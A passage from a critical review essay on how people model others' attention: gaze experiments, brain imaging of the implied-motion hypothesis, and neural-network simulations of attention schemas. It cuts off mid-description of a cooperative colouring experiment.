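To separate these explanations, Dawson and colleagues showed the images to 100 new people and told them that a computer had placed the cursor at random. The preference for faces was no longer statistically reliable. Another 100 people read that a computer vision system had placed the cursor while searching for faces and other objects. They favoured faces, but less than the first group had, and mainly when the cursor was 15 or 30 pixels away. Dawson and colleagues conclude that people attribute a mind even to a marker of someone's gaze, and that this influences what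 they think the person is looking at. In Bayesian terms, people give faces a higher prior when they believe the looker is human.

The comparison with the random computer is weaker than it looks because that group applied a much stricter standard. Their rate of hits fell by about 80 per cent when the cursor was 15 pixels from the edge, whereas each 15-pixel step in the first experiment reduced it by only about 20 per cent. The instructions for the other two groups mentioned inaccuracies in the cursor, but this group was only asked to say whether it had landed on something. If people reject nearly every cursor that isn't touching its target, a preference for faces is hard to detect.

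The target-seeking computer is a fairer comparison, and with it the preference was smaller but still present. Some of the remaining difference could come from differences between the groups of participants, since Dawson and colleagues recruited the first group partly through posters at two universities and the later groups through an online recruitment site. Still, the results fit those from gaze cueing, where beliefs about who controlled a robot's eyes also had an effect.

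Researchers could also strengthen the moving-spot experiments by telling some participants that a search program had moved the spot, then asking them which path was the original. If these participants chose the human path as often as people who knew its source, they would probably be relying on a general sense of what orderly movement looks like.

### Using earlier looks to anticipate a later one

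Most eye movements in a conversation aren't meant as signals. Ruth may look at several things before she catches Tom's eye and glances pointedly at the door. *The effect of non-communicative eye movements on joint attention* (Caruana, Alhasan and colleagues, 2020) uses a game based on this situation. A burglar hides in one of six houses on a screen. The participant searches the top three, and an on-screen character called Alan searches the bottom three. Participants believed that a researcher in the next room was controlling Alan with his eyes, but a computer program controlled Alan.

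When participants found nothing, they had to wait while Alan looked at one or two more houses, made eye contact and then looked at the house with the burglar. The researchers measured how soon the participant's eyes started moving towards that house. In one version of the game, the last house Alan looked at before eye contact was random. In another, a character called Tony always looked at the burglar's house just before eye contact, so his search predicted where he would look afterwards. A third version had no search, and in control versions an arrow replaced the eyes.

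People responded more slowly after random looks than after predictive ones or none at all. Both differences were smaller with eyes than with arrows. These comparisons came from two experiments with different participants, so Alhasan and Caruana (2023), in *Evidence for the adaptive parsing of non-communicative eye movements during joint attention*, had the same 29 people play every version:

| Before the final cue | Average response to eyes | Average response to arrows |
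|---|---|---|
| Random search | 475 ms | 471 ms |
| No search | 445 ms | 382 ms |
| Predictive search | 339 ms | 339 ms |

Compared with no search, a predictive search sped up responses by 106 milliseconds with eyes and 44 with arrows. A random search slowed responses by 89 milliseconds with arrows and 30 with eyes, though the slowing with eyes was not statistically reliable. Alhasan and Caruana conclude that people are better at using informative eye movements and ignoring uninformative ones than they are at doing the same with arrows. They suggest that this comes from long experience of other people's eyes or from an innate sensitivity to eye contact.

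But people responded no faster to eyes than to arrows after a predictive search, and about equally slowly to both after a random one. The advantage for eyes depends entirely on the version with no search, where people responded 63 milliseconds faster to arrows than to eyes. If an arrow is easier to see than a small change in a pair of eyes, that could explain both the gap and the apparent advantage.

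The predictive search clearly helped, whichever cue people saw. Caruana and colleagues suggest that participants might reason that a searcher stops once he has found what he wants, so the last house he looked at is probably the right one. That would show some understanding of why people look at things. But an arrow isn't searching for anything, and predictive arrows still made participants faster, even though they had read that the arrow would change direction at random during the search phase.

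They may have learned the pattern without thinking about their partner's reasons, and perhaps without noticing it, since only six people reported a difference between Alan's searches and Tony's. Or their attention may have stayed where the last cue directed it, which would speed up a second move to the same house and slow down a move to any other.

Trials with Alan could help distinguish learning from lingering attention, because his last random look should sometimes have landed on the burglar's house. If attention lingers, people should respond on those trials about as quickly as they do to Tony. If they have learned that Tony's last look is informative and Alan's is not, they should benefit less when Alan's last look happens to be at the right house. The benefit of Tony's searches should also grow over a block as people learn his habit, whereas lingering attention would help from the first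 trial.

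## Brain measurements and the implied-motion hypothesis

If Tom's brain responds differently when Ruth looks for her phone than when the phone catches her eye, his brain is registering more than where her eyes point, even if he can't say which happened. Researchers can use brain measurements to look for such differences directly, without relying on small changes in how fast he presses a key.

Three regions come up repeatedly in this research. The superior temporal sulcus (STS) is a long groove on the side of the brain, and parts of it respond when people see someone's eyes or head turn. Its back end runs into the temporo-parietal junction (TPJ), above and behind the ear, which is active in many tasks that involve thinking about other people's beliefs. Researchers draw the border differently, so the same area may be called STS in one study and TPJ in another. MT+, a little further back, is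 a group of areas that specialise in visual motion. Wen, Thompson and colleagues (2025) could tell from MT+ activity whether something was moving towards or away from the viewer (*Single-Trial fMRI Decoding of 3D Motion with Stereoscopic and Perspective Cues*).

Most of the studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that lag a few seconds behind the activity of neurons. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. In fMRI decoding, researchers train a computer program called a classifier to identify which of two conditions a pattern of activity came from, then test it on new patterns. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. If the classifier reliably does better, the patterns contain some information about the difference between the conditions.

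Decoding can't show what the decoded information is or whether the brain uses it. Researchers have decoded the orientation of striped patterns for well over a decade, but according to *No evidence for confounding orientation-dependent fixational eye movements under baseline conditions*, they still disagree about the neural mechanism that makes this possible. Participants' eye movements are a common worry. *Brain representations of motion and position in the double-drift illusion* tested whether small tracking movements explained what was decoded from MT+ and found no sign that they did.

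### Stories about attention

Guterstam and colleagues used decoding to look for the difference between endogenous and exogenous attention. In their 2021 study, 32 people read short stories in a scanner. In each story, someone either searched for an object or had their attention caught by it. Half the stories were about "you" and half were about a named person. After each story, participants answered a question about the setting or the object, never about attention. No participant guessed the purpose of the study.

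The classifier distinguished the two kinds of attention in the left TPJ with 52.9 per cent accuracy (95 per cent confidence interval 50.7 to 55.2). Its accuracy was not reliably above chance in the right TPJ (51.4 per cent) or in the other four theory-of-mind regions that the researchers had selected in advance. A search of the whole brain found no results that remained significant after statistical correction.

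fMRI patterns are noisy, so accuracy can be low even when the difference between two kinds of story is obvious to any reader. The region that gave the 52.9 per cent result distinguished stories about people from stories about objects such as cameras and spotlights only 57 to 61 per cent of the time.

Guterstam and colleagues consider two other explanations. Readers might have imagined shifting their own attention, but then the brain's network for directing attention by choice should also have distinguished the stories, and it did not. Stories about searching might also have made readers think harder about the character's mind. That should have raised overall activity in the TPJ, but the researchers found no increase.

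The wording is a harder problem. Characters in one set of stories were "trying to find" things, while those in the other had their gaze "captured". The classifier may have picked up differences in the meaning or grammar of these phrases. Guterstam and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on reading might explain why the result appeared on the left, the side usually more involved in language. The stories about objects can't test this explanation because they came in only one version. A better comparison would include stories about a security camera that either sweeps a room for a red bag or swings round when one moves. If the classifier could also tell those stories apart from activity in the left TPJ, the result would have little to do with minds.

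Readers in the study were also told which kind of attention was involved, whereas Tom has to work it out by watching Ruth. At best, the study shows that the brain keeps track of the distinction once people have been told about it. The behavioural choice advantage concerns the earlier step of detecting the distinction.

### Monitoring one's own attention and someone else's

A classifier trained on the stories about "you" could also distinguish the two kinds of attention in stories about other people, and vice versa, with an average accuracy of 51.9 per cent. This fits attention schema theory's claim that people use shared machinery to model their own attention and other people's. But the same phrases appeared in both sets of stories, and the result only just reached statistical significance.

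*Monitoring Attention in Self and Others* (Christian, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim without stories. The researchers scanned 28 people during four tasks. In one, participants concentrated on their breathing and pressed a button when they noticed that their mind had wandered. In another, they watched a video of a man doing the same exercise and pressed the button when they thought his mind had wandered. In the two control tasks, they counted breaths, their own in one and the man's in the other, and pressed the button at every fifth breath. For the three seconds before each press, the researchers subtracted brain activity during counting from brain activity during monitoring.

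The table gives the highest *t* value in each area. A *t* value is the average difference in activity between monitoring and counting, relative to the uncertainty in that difference. It is negative when activity was lower during monitoring.

| Area | Monitoring one's own attention | Monitoring the man's attention |
|---|---|---|
| Right TPJ | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Left TPJ | 5.1 | No reliable difference |
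| Inner surface of the frontal lobes | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Right insula and nearby frontal cortex | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Left insula and nearby frontal cortex | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Precuneus, on the inner surface towards the back | Part of a larger active area (5.2) | −4.4 |

The overlap is considerable, particularly in the right TPJ and the frontal lobes. The precuneus is an exception. The paper's abstract lists it among the areas active when people monitored the man, but its measured activity was lower then than when they counted his breaths. Even in the right TPJ, the two peaks were in slightly different places, though Christian and colleagues say noise could explain this.

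Deciding whether a mind has wandered takes more judgement than counting to five, so some of the shared activity may come from making an uncertain decision, or from noticing that something has gone wrong, rather than from a model of attention. Christian and colleagues themselves suggest that activity in the insula and part of the frontal lobes reflects detecting a mismatch between expected and actual attention. Asking participants to judge something equally uncertain about the man, such as whether he was getting uncomfortable, would show how much of the overlap is specific to attention.

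The scans also record brain activity while people make a judgement, whether or not that judgement is correct. Participants probably misjudged the meditating man quite often, as observers did in the earlier experiment with videos of faces.

### A gaze-following area

Neither of these studies required participants to work out what someone was looking at. Earlier scans of people doing this had shown a "gaze-following patch" towards the back of the temporal lobe. The patch was more active when people used the direction of a face's gaze to pick out a target than when they used the colour of its irises. This made it the best candidate for Baron-Cohen's eye direction detector.

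Monkeys seem to have a corresponding patch in the STS, where researchers can record from single neurons. In 2020, Ramezanpour and Thier reported neurons there that linked another's gaze to the object being looked at, but only when that link was relevant to the task. Chong, Ramezanpour and Thier later disrupted the patch with electrical stimulation and drugs. The monkeys became worse at following gaze when they were supposed to, and at ignoring it when they were not. This is stronger evidence than a scan can provide because it shows that the monkeys needed the patch for the task, though it doesn't show that the patch handles only gaze.

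In *Gaze and Arrows*, Görner, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2024) cast doubt on the idea that the human patch is specialised for gaze. In the original task, used with both people and monkeys, the face first looked straight ahead and then at the target, so its eyes appeared to move. Görner and colleagues replaced the first picture with a blank screen and added a version with arrows. In 20 participants, they could not reproduce the patch by comparing gaze direction with iris colour, but comparing arrow direction with arrow colour showed activity that overlapped with it. The patch may have appeared in earlier studies because it responds to motion.

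The study had no condition with moving eyes, so it can't confirm that explanation. The researchers also did not correct their thresholds for the number of brain locations they tested. They found a spot in the left TPJ that was active for gaze but not for arrows, and they describe a patient who had trouble using gaze as a cue after damage to the upper part of the right temporal lobe but could still use arrows. Some part of the brain may well be specialised for gaze, even if this patch is not.

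### Gaze as a gentle push

A photograph of a running animal can activate MT+ although nothing in it moves, an effect known as implied motion. Arvid Guterstam, Michael Graziano and their colleagues propose that the brain treats attention similarly. When Tom sees Ruth looking at her phone, his brain would generate a signal of motion from her eyes to the phone, too weak for him to notice. They suggest that such signals help people track who is attending to what in a crowded scene. These signals might also explain why many cultures have believed that something streams out of the eyes.

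The hypothesis predicts that the signal will run from the eyes to the object, disappear when a blindfold covers the eyes, and affect how people perceive or judge other things.

Guterstam, Kean and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit model of other people's visual attention as an invisible, force-carrying beam*, began by testing whether people treat gaze as if it pushed on things. Participants saw a paper tube standing on a table with a man's face to one side, and adjusted a line to show how far the tube could tilt before it fell. If his gaze pushed gently on the tube, it should be able to lean further towards him than away from him. The researchers measured the difference between the two angles in four experiments:

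| Condition | Participants | Extra tilt towards the face | Reliably above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes open | 147 | 0.64° | Yes |
| Eyes blindfolded | Same 147 | 0.15° | No |
| Face turned towards the tube | 25 | 0.67° | Yes |
| Face turned away from the tube | Same 25 | −0.26° | No |
| Described as looking at the tube | 15 | 0.63° | Yes |
| Described as looking past it at a wall | Another 15 | 0.12° | No |
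| Tube described as heavy concrete | 17 | 0.11° | No |

The effect corresponds to a force of about a hundredth of a newton, like a barely detectable breeze. Nobody reported noticing the effect, and only about 5 per cent of those surveyed said they believed that anything leaves the eyes during vision.

The pattern is neat, but a reliable effect in one condition and an unreliable one in another don't establish a difference between them. The descriptions of where the man was looking matter most for attention, because both groups saw the same face at the same angle. The difference between those groups was 0.63 − 0.12 = 0.51°. From the published standard errors of 0.26° and 0.42°, the standard error of that difference is

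√(0.26² + 0.42²) ≈ 0.49°

This difference is about as large as its standard error, and researchers usually treat a difference as reliable only when it is about twice its standard error. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that beliefs about what the man was attending to changed people's judgements. The difference between a face turned towards the tube and one turned away is larger, at 0.93°, but an arrow might produce it too.

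### Gaze and real motion in the scanner

If the brain represents gaze as motion, a classifier that has learned to recognise real motion should also recognise the direction of a gaze. Guterstam, Wilterson and colleagues (2020), in *Other people's gaze encoded as implied motion in the human brain*, tested this with 32 people. Participants kept their eyes on a central spot and saw one of three things for a second and a half:

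- a field of dots drifting left or right;
- a still cartoon face looking across the screen at a tree;
- the same face and tree, with a blindfold over the eyes.

The researchers trained the classifier only on the moving dots, then asked it which way the face was pointing. It did better when the eyes were open in three places:

| Area | Eyes open | Blindfolded |
|---|---|---|
| Right MT+ | 53.5% | 49.7% |
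| Right TPJ, at the back of the STS | 55.0% | 47.6% |
| Left TPJ | 52.4% | 48.5% |

Each participant supplied 40 patterns for the test with open eyes, so 53.5 per cent is about 21.4 correct answers, compared with 20 from guessing. The figures come from the best-performing spot in each area, which tends to make an effect look larger than it is. In the right TPJ, about a third of the gap between the conditions came from the classifier doing worse than chance with the blindfold. The left MT+ showed no effect.

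Training the classifier on one kind of stimulus and testing it on another is a strength, because it could not rely on learning what the pictures looked like. But participants' own attention may have moved in the direction of the gaze, as it does in gaze-cueing experiments. Drifting dots could also draw attention to one side. The classifier might then have learned to recognise a shift in the participant's attention rather than motion attributed to the face. Eye tracking showed that participants kept their eyes on the spot 97 per cent of the time, but it can't rule out a shift of attention without eye movement.

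Görner and three colleagues raised a different objection in *Does the brain encode the gaze of others as beams emitted by their eyes?*, a 2020 letter to the journal that published the study. They suggested that participants might have expected the person to act, for instance by reaching for the tree or walking towards it. An expected action would also imply motion in that direction.

In *Reply to Görner et al.: Encoding gaze as implied motion* (2020), Guterstam and Graziano accept that their results don't rule this out but consider it less likely, partly because the picture showed only a head, with nothing that could reach or walk. They also point to behavioural experiments in which the effect depended on what they said the face was attending to. The original paper had also noted that people rarely reach for trees, and that the blindfold weakened the effect.

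The blindfold doesn't help much, because a person who can't see the tree is also less likely to walk towards it. The experiments with different descriptions are a better answer in principle, but the one with the tube and the wall is too small to be strong evidence. Guterstam and Graziano's most useful concession is that all their evidence up to then was correlational. They proposed testing whether adding real motion to a scene changed people's judgements of attention.

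### Adding motion to the scene

Guterstam and Graziano published that experiment later the same year in *Visual motion assists in social cognition* (2020). They showed people two mirror-image faces, one on each side of an object such as a ball. The eyes pointed slightly downwards, so it was unclear whether either face was looking at the object. Dots moved at random across the background, except in a strip between one face and the object, where 30 per cent of them drifted towards the object. Only about 1 per cent of participants reported noticing this drift.

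Asked which face was attending more to the ball, people chose the one with the drifting dots 52.5 per cent of the time. That is about one extra choice in every 40. The figure combines three experiments with 279 people, each of which found an effect in the same direction. Three control experiments found no reliable effect:

| Change to the experiment | Choices matching the drift |
|---|---|
| Dots drifted from the ball to the face | 50.8% |
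| Compass needles replaced the faces, and people judged which pointed more towards the ball | 49.3% |
| People judged which person would reach for the ball first | 50.5% |

Together, the three controls averaged 50.2 per cent, reliably less than the 52.5 per cent for judgements of attention. The question about reaching is a good response to the letter, because if motion towards an object represents an expected action, the drift should have affected predictions of who would reach. But the published comparison combines all three controls, so it doesn't establish that judgements of attention and reaching differ.

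The experiment provides causal evidence that motion can influence judgements of attention, but it doesn't show that the brain normally produces such motion itself. Participants had no other reason to prefer one face over the other, so a very weak cue could sway their choice. A faint line drawn from one face to the ball might have the same effect, but that wouldn't be evidence that the brain draws such lines.

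### Aftereffects of looking at a gaze

People who stare at a waterfall and then look at the rocks beside it see the rocks drift upwards. Neurons that respond to downward motion have become less responsive, so the activity of neurons that respond to upward motion outweighs theirs. If seeing someone's gaze generates a motion signal, that signal should produce a similar aftereffect.

The first evidence came from response times. In Guterstam and Graziano's *Implied motion as a possible mechanism for encoding other people's attention* (2020), people who had just seen a face looking at an object were slower to detect dots moving in the direction of the gaze. The task was easy, with an average accuracy of 91 per cent, so it could not show whether gaze changed which way the dots appeared to move.

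Renet, Randall and Guterstam (2024) made the task harder in *A motion aftereffect from viewing other people's gaze*. Participants saw a face looking at a tree, followed by dots in the space between the two. At most 30 per cent of the dots moved together, and participants said whether the overall motion was to the left or right. The researchers estimated how much real motion each person needed to be equally likely to give either answer. Without an aftereffect, this amount should be zero.

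The 59 people who saw the face look at the tree had an average balance point of 1.18 per cent. This means about one dot in 85 had to move in the direction of the gaze to cancel an apparent drift the opposite way. Another 64 people saw the face looking away from the tree, and their average was −0.47 per cent, not reliably different from zero. Here the researchers did compare the two groups directly, and they found a reliable difference. A tendency to answer with the direction of the gaze can't explain the result, because it would have shifted the balance point the other way.

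The main weakness is that Renet and colleagues excluded 45 per cent of participants, mostly for failing to see which way the dots were moving even when the direction was clearest. They had set the criteria in advance, and people who can't do the task can't provide useful data. Still, the result applies only to people who are fairly good at detecting motion.

An aftereffect of real motion is confined to the part of the visual field where the motion appeared. Renet, Löfström and colleagues (2026), in *Motion aftereffects from viewing another's gaze*, looked for the same limit in ten experiments with 42 to 59 people each. The dots appeared on the face's line of sight or at one of four heights above and below it, and the face either had open eyes or wore a blindfold:

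| Position of the dots | Balance point, eyes open | Balance point, blindfolded |
|---|---|---|
| Far above | 0.23% | 0.53% |
| Just above | 0.96% | 0.21% |
| On the line of sight | 1.36% | 0.55% |
| Just below | 0.25% | 0.67% |
| Far below | 0.39% | 0.29% |

Only the result for open eyes on the line of sight was reliably above zero after correction. Renet and colleagues conclude that the implied motion occupies the space between the person and the object.

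They tested each result against zero, but zero may be the wrong baseline. All ten averages are positive, including the five with a blindfold, which should have produced no effect. Those five average 0.45 per cent, with a standard error of about 0.20, so something other than gaze may be raising the balance point. Comparing open with covered eyes on the line of sight is more informative, but the difference is 0.81 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.56, which is not reliable. The experiments replicate the basic aftereffect in new participants, but they don't convincingly show that it depends on the eyes being open or that it is confined to the line of sight.

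### What the signal would represent

Even if the signal exists, it would be a limited model of attention. A stream from Ruth's eyes to her phone could show Tom's brain who is looking, at what, and perhaps how intently, but not whether she chose to look or how long she is likely to continue. An eye direction detector that also recognised blindfolds could supply much of the same information.

None of these experiments clearly separates attention from gaze. Researchers could do so by showing all participants the same open-eyed face pointed at a tree, then telling some that the person is studying the tree and others that the person is absorbed in a phone call. A signal that tracks attention should be weaker in the second group, but one that tracks gaze should not.

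### Evidence from other laboratories

The evidence for implied motion comes almost entirely from one group. Guterstam is an author of every study described here that reports the effect. He did the early work with Graziano at Princeton and now leads a team in Sweden. Karolinska Institutet's *Social Perception* describes that team's research. Graziano is also an author of the story study and the mind-wandering study, so most of the scans bearing on attention schema theory come from the laboratory that developed it. The results may still be right, but small effects are particularly sensitive to choices about design and analysis, and a group that reuses its own methods may carry any flaws in them from one study to the next.

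Electrodes inside the skull could provide a more direct test because they measure electrical activity rather than blood oxygen. Shahin, Stevens and colleagues (2023) report electrode recordings from four neurosurgical patients in a conference abstract, *Exploring the electrophysiological basis of a novel mechanism for the social perception*. A classifier trained on moving dots identified the direction of an open-eyed face's gaze with 57 to 67 per cent accuracy, and the direction of a blindfolded face with 40 to 50 per cent. Guterstam helped lead this study too.

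The informative electrodes were at the TPJ and deep in the temporal lobe, in structures such as the hippocampus and amygdala. The abstract includes no results from MT+, where the hypothesis most clearly predicts a signal. Surgeons place electrodes according to each patient's medical needs, so there may have been none in MT+. The recordings, from four patients, support the claim that gaze-related activity resembles motion-related activity, but not that the visual motion system produces the gaze-related activity.

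No independent laboratory appears to have published a direct replication. *Gaze and Arrows* comes closest to an outside test, with mixed results. Görner and colleagues found that still pictures of a gazing face activated areas associated with visual motion, and they mention implied motion as a possible reason. But arrows activated those areas at least as much, which weakens the case that the signal represents another person's attention. They also cite work attributing some apparent effects of implied motion to simple features of the pictures, such as orientation and size.

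Their experiment measured how active these areas were, not whether the pattern of activity matched motion in a particular direction. The 2020 scans tested for that match but included no arrows. An independent team could combine the two designs by training a classifier on moving dots and testing it on faces, blindfolded faces and arrows. If the classifier recognised the direction of arrows as well as gaze, the shared pattern would probably reflect direction in general, or the observer's own shift of attention.

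## Simulations of agents that model attention

Brain scans can show that people use some of the same regions to monitor their own attention and someone else's. But nobody can remove a person's model of their own attention to test whether they get worse at judging other people's. Researchers can do something close to this with artificial neural networks by training some to model their own attention and others without such a model, then comparing how well the two kinds judge other networks or work with them. Any reliable difference must come from what the researchers added, though that may include more than a model of attention.

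### Attention in a transformer

Many of these simulations use a transformer, the type of network behind modern chatbots. A transformer that classifies pictures first divides each picture into small squares called patches. It then updates its description of each patch by mixing in information from the others. Attention weights determine how much each patch contributes.

To calculate the weights, the network gives each patch a score, *s*, for how relevant it seems, and converts the scores into shares of a fixed total:

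weight of a patch = exp(*s* for that patch) / sum of exp(*s*) for all patches

Suppose a picture of a golf ball on a lawn has only three patches, showing the ball, the grass and the sky, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The values of exp(*s*) are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ball has the most influence on what the network does next. Training adjusts how the network calculates the scores so that it classifies more pictures correctly, without any labels showing which patches matter.

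Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, notes that the relationship between biological attention and attention in artificial networks is not always clear. One difference is that human attention is much scarcer. A person's eyes visit only a few places a second, whereas a transformer calculates weights for every pair of patches at once, in each of several parallel "heads". In the networks that Farrell and colleagues tested, one picture produced 257 × 257 = 66,049 scores in each of six heads.

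Transformers also have no clear counterpart to Ruth deciding to check her phone. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) suggests that attention drawn by a conspicuous stimulus could be a limited variant of what transformers do. It describes voluntary attention as different in a key way, because higher brain regions send signals that change how sensory regions work.

Farrell and colleagues argue that attention follows the same underlying principle in brains and artificial networks, because in both it gives some information more influence over what happens next. That makes it reasonable to test attention schema theory in networks, though success there can't show that brains use an attention schema.

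### Giving a network an attention schema

Farrell and colleagues adapted a design that Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) had introduced in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*. In the adapted version, a network with an attention schema classifies a picture in five steps:

1. The transformer calculates attention scores and applies them to the picture.
2. A recurrent module, which can carry information over from one input to the next, takes in the result.
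3. One set of layers uses the module's output to predict the network's final attention.
4. Another set uses the same output to revise the attention, keeping some scores and setting others to zero.
5. The network applies the revised scores to the picture and classifies it.

Training reduces a weighted sum of two errors:

total error = 0.95 × classification error + 0.05 × prediction error

Training therefore rewards the network much more for classifying pictures correctly than for predicting itself. Reducing classification error by 0.01 counts as much as reducing prediction error by 0.19.

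A network that predicts its own attention can reduce its prediction error by getting better at predicting or by changing its attention so that there is less to predict.

This is much simpler than the attention schema that Graziano describes. It predicts the network's attention to a single still picture, so it doesn't need to represent how attention moves between objects or how long it stays on each one. It also doesn't need to represent whether attention was directed deliberately or captured by a stimulus.

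### Earlier agents

The first simulations in this line of work examined how an agent controls its own attention. In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained an agent by trial and reward to control a simple form of visual attention. The agent was worse at learning the task if they removed its attention schema, its model of that attention, before training. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024) further examined how such a model helps to control attention. Both studies bear on the theory's claim about this control, but neither tested whether an agent could judge another agent's attention.

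Liu and colleagues compared five attention designs in groups of agents. One design had no recurrent module, and three placed a recurrent module before attention, after it or alongside it. In the fifth, which corresponds to attention schema theory, the module predicted the agent's attention and could switch parts of it off. In a game called GhostRun, agents that could see only part of their surroundings lost points for every ghost that any of them could see. In MazeCleaners, two agents shared a reward for cleaning a maze quickly.

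The fifth design did best in both games, though Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage "marginal". Of the variants they tried, the best either used the module to switch off attention scores or passed the predicted attention to the part of the network that chose actions. A variant that predicted its attention but did not use the prediction did less well, which suggests that the benefit came at least partly from control.

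Neither game required an agent to report what another was attending to. An agent that kept its own attention on the ghosts would have earned more for its team even if it had ignored its teammates. The results therefore fit the social part of the theory but don't test it directly.

### Reading another network's attention

Farrell and colleagues ran a more direct test in a study first posted in November 2024 and last revised in August 2025. They based the test on the moving-spot experiments, in which people distinguished real gaze paths from altered ones.

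The researchers first trained networks, with and without schemas, to sort pictures into two categories. Some networks distinguished parachutes from benches, others French horns from cassette players, and others golf balls from garbage trucks. Each network then took one of two roles. A "sender" classified 730 new pictures while the researchers recorded the attention scores from three of its six heads. They also made a copy of each recording with the scores shuffled.

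A "receiver" had to classify recordings from a sender as real or scrambled. The researchers retrained only its last few layers, using 1,314 labelled recordings, and tested it on another 146. The receiver had always learned a different picture task from the sender, so it could not succeed by recognising golf balls.

Farrell and colleagues repeated this 27 times for each combination of sender and receiver. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

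| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender with a schema | 80.87% | 70.61% | 75.74% |
| Sender without a schema | 54.58% | 52.78% | 53.68% |
| Average | 67.73% | 61.70% | |

Giving the sender a schema raised average accuracy from 53.68% to 75.74%, or about 22 percentage points. Giving the receiver one raised it from 61.70% to 67.73%, or about 6 points. Both effects were statistically reliable, but a schema did much more to make a network's own attention easy to read than to improve its ability to read another network's attention.

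The 6 points are also an average of two different results. A schema in the receiver added about 10 points when the sender had one too, but only 1.8 points when the sender had none. The standard error of that 1.8-point difference is about 1.7 points, so the schema did not reliably help the receiver with an ordinary network's attention. General knowledge of how attention works should have helped with both kinds of sender.

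A supporter of the theory could reply that the ordinary senders' recordings may have contained almost nothing to detect, in which case even a good reader would have failed. Also, if the theory is right, everyone has an attention schema, so the top row is the fairer comparison with people. In that row, the receiver's schema added 10 points, a respectable effect.

Farrell and colleagues emphasise the benefit to the sender. They relate it to *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024), in which Premakumar and colleagues trained networks to predict the activity of their own inner layers while doing visual or language tasks. Those networks became simpler and more regular. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that part of learning to model oneself is "learning to make oneself modelable".

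If this applies to people, Ruth's model of her own attention may make her easier for Tom to follow, whether or not he models his own. Farrell and colleagues suggest that research on social cognition has focused too little on what makes a person easy to read. They note that being easy to read is probably a disadvantage in competition.

### What the receivers learned

Unlike the human task, the receivers' task involved no sequence of events. People watched a spot move from place to place, so scrambling changed the order of its movements. The networks received a single array of numbers for each picture, and scrambling rearranged the numbers within it, so no receiver had to predict what attention would do next.

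The receivers, unlike people, also had feedback, and they went through their labelled examples 800 times. Their score of 80.87 per cent therefore shows how easily a network can learn the difference, not that modelling its own attention had already taught it what real attention looks like.

It is also unclear how the receiver's schema would have helped. The researchers gave the receiver the recordings in place of a picture. While it judged them, its schema was predicting the receiver's own attention to that input, not the sender's attention. Any benefit must have come indirectly, from how training with a schema had shaped the frozen layers. This is quite different from Graziano's proposal that people use a model of their own attention to represent someone else's.

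Researchers could test the proposal without labels. They could give the receiver's schema recordings of another network's attention in place of the receiver's own, some real and some scrambled, and measure the schema's prediction errors. If the schema had learned general facts about attention, its errors should be larger for the scrambled recordings.

The sender's advantage may have a simple explanation too, because sparse attention patterns may just be easier to tell from scrambled ones. A schema sets some attention scores to zero, which makes the final attention sparser. Farrell and colleagues recorded these revised scores from senders with schemas but the original scores from senders without schemas.

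Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary sender spreads its attention almost evenly over eight patches:

0.13, 0.12, 0.13, 0.12, 0.12, 0.13, 0.12, 0.13

Shuffling these numbers changes very little. A sender that switches off most of its scores might instead produce:

0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0

If the agent usually keeps patches that are next to each other, shuffling will usually separate them. A receiver could then get most answers right by checking whether the large numbers are together, without any knowledge of attention.

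Farrell and colleagues could reasonably answer that sparse, tidy attention is what "easier to read" means, and that a schema that produces it still helps. But in that case other ways of making attention sparse should help just as much, and the model of attention would not be essential. The experiment can't show whether it is essential, because the networks with schemas differed from the others in several ways at once. They had a recurrent module, could switch off scores, and had to predict their own attention.

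A better comparison would keep the module and the switching but reduce the weight on prediction from 0.05 to zero. If senders trained this way were just as easy to read, self-prediction would not explain the 22 points. Researchers could also replace the scrambled recordings with real ones the sender made while looking at a different picture. These would be equally sparse, so a receiver given both the picture and the recording would have to detect whether the attention suited the picture.

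### Added complexity

Farrell and colleagues considered whether a schema helps only because it makes a network more complex. Networks with and without schemas were about equally accurate at their original picture task. In a second experiment, they retrained the last layers on a new picture task instead of on attention recordings. Networks with schemas again did no better, so a schema does not seem to make retraining easier in general.

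This counts against the crudest version of the objection. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and ordinary pictures are a poor match for arrays of attention scores. Retraining the networks to recognise scrambled versions of another kind of array, such as maps of rainfall, would show more clearly whether the benefit is specific to attention.

Later work found that a kind of attention schema can also help a network working alone. In *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025) added a module to a transformer. The module compresses the transformer's attention scores into a limited set of learned codes and reconstructs the scores from those codes, and the network then adds the reconstruction to the original scores. The codes give the network a simplified description of its attention, as the theory requires, but the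 module learns to reproduce current attention rather than forecast it.

ASAC improved accuracy on a range of picture tasks. The largest gain, from about 79 to 97 per cent, came when a network had to do two different tasks with the same images of dots. Gains on language tasks were smaller. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 58.7 to 62.4 per cent, but scores for rating the similarity of two sentences hardly changed. ASAC made networks more vulnerable to one type of misleading image in some tests and less vulnerable in others.

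Saxena and colleagues did not test whether ASAC helps a network to judge or cooperate with others. Farrell and colleagues found that an attention schema had benefits only in tasks involving another network's attention. The two designs are too different to compare directly, but Saxena and colleagues' results make it premature to conclude that attention schemas have mainly social benefits in artificial networks.

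### Colouring a picture together

In their last experiment, Farrell and colleagues tested cooperation. Two networks saw the same picture and took part in a series of turns, each choosing which pixels to colour. They could see what each had coloured before but not what the other was choosing now. They shared a reward on each turn:

reward = (0.5 × new pixels) / (1 + 1.7 × overlapping pixels)

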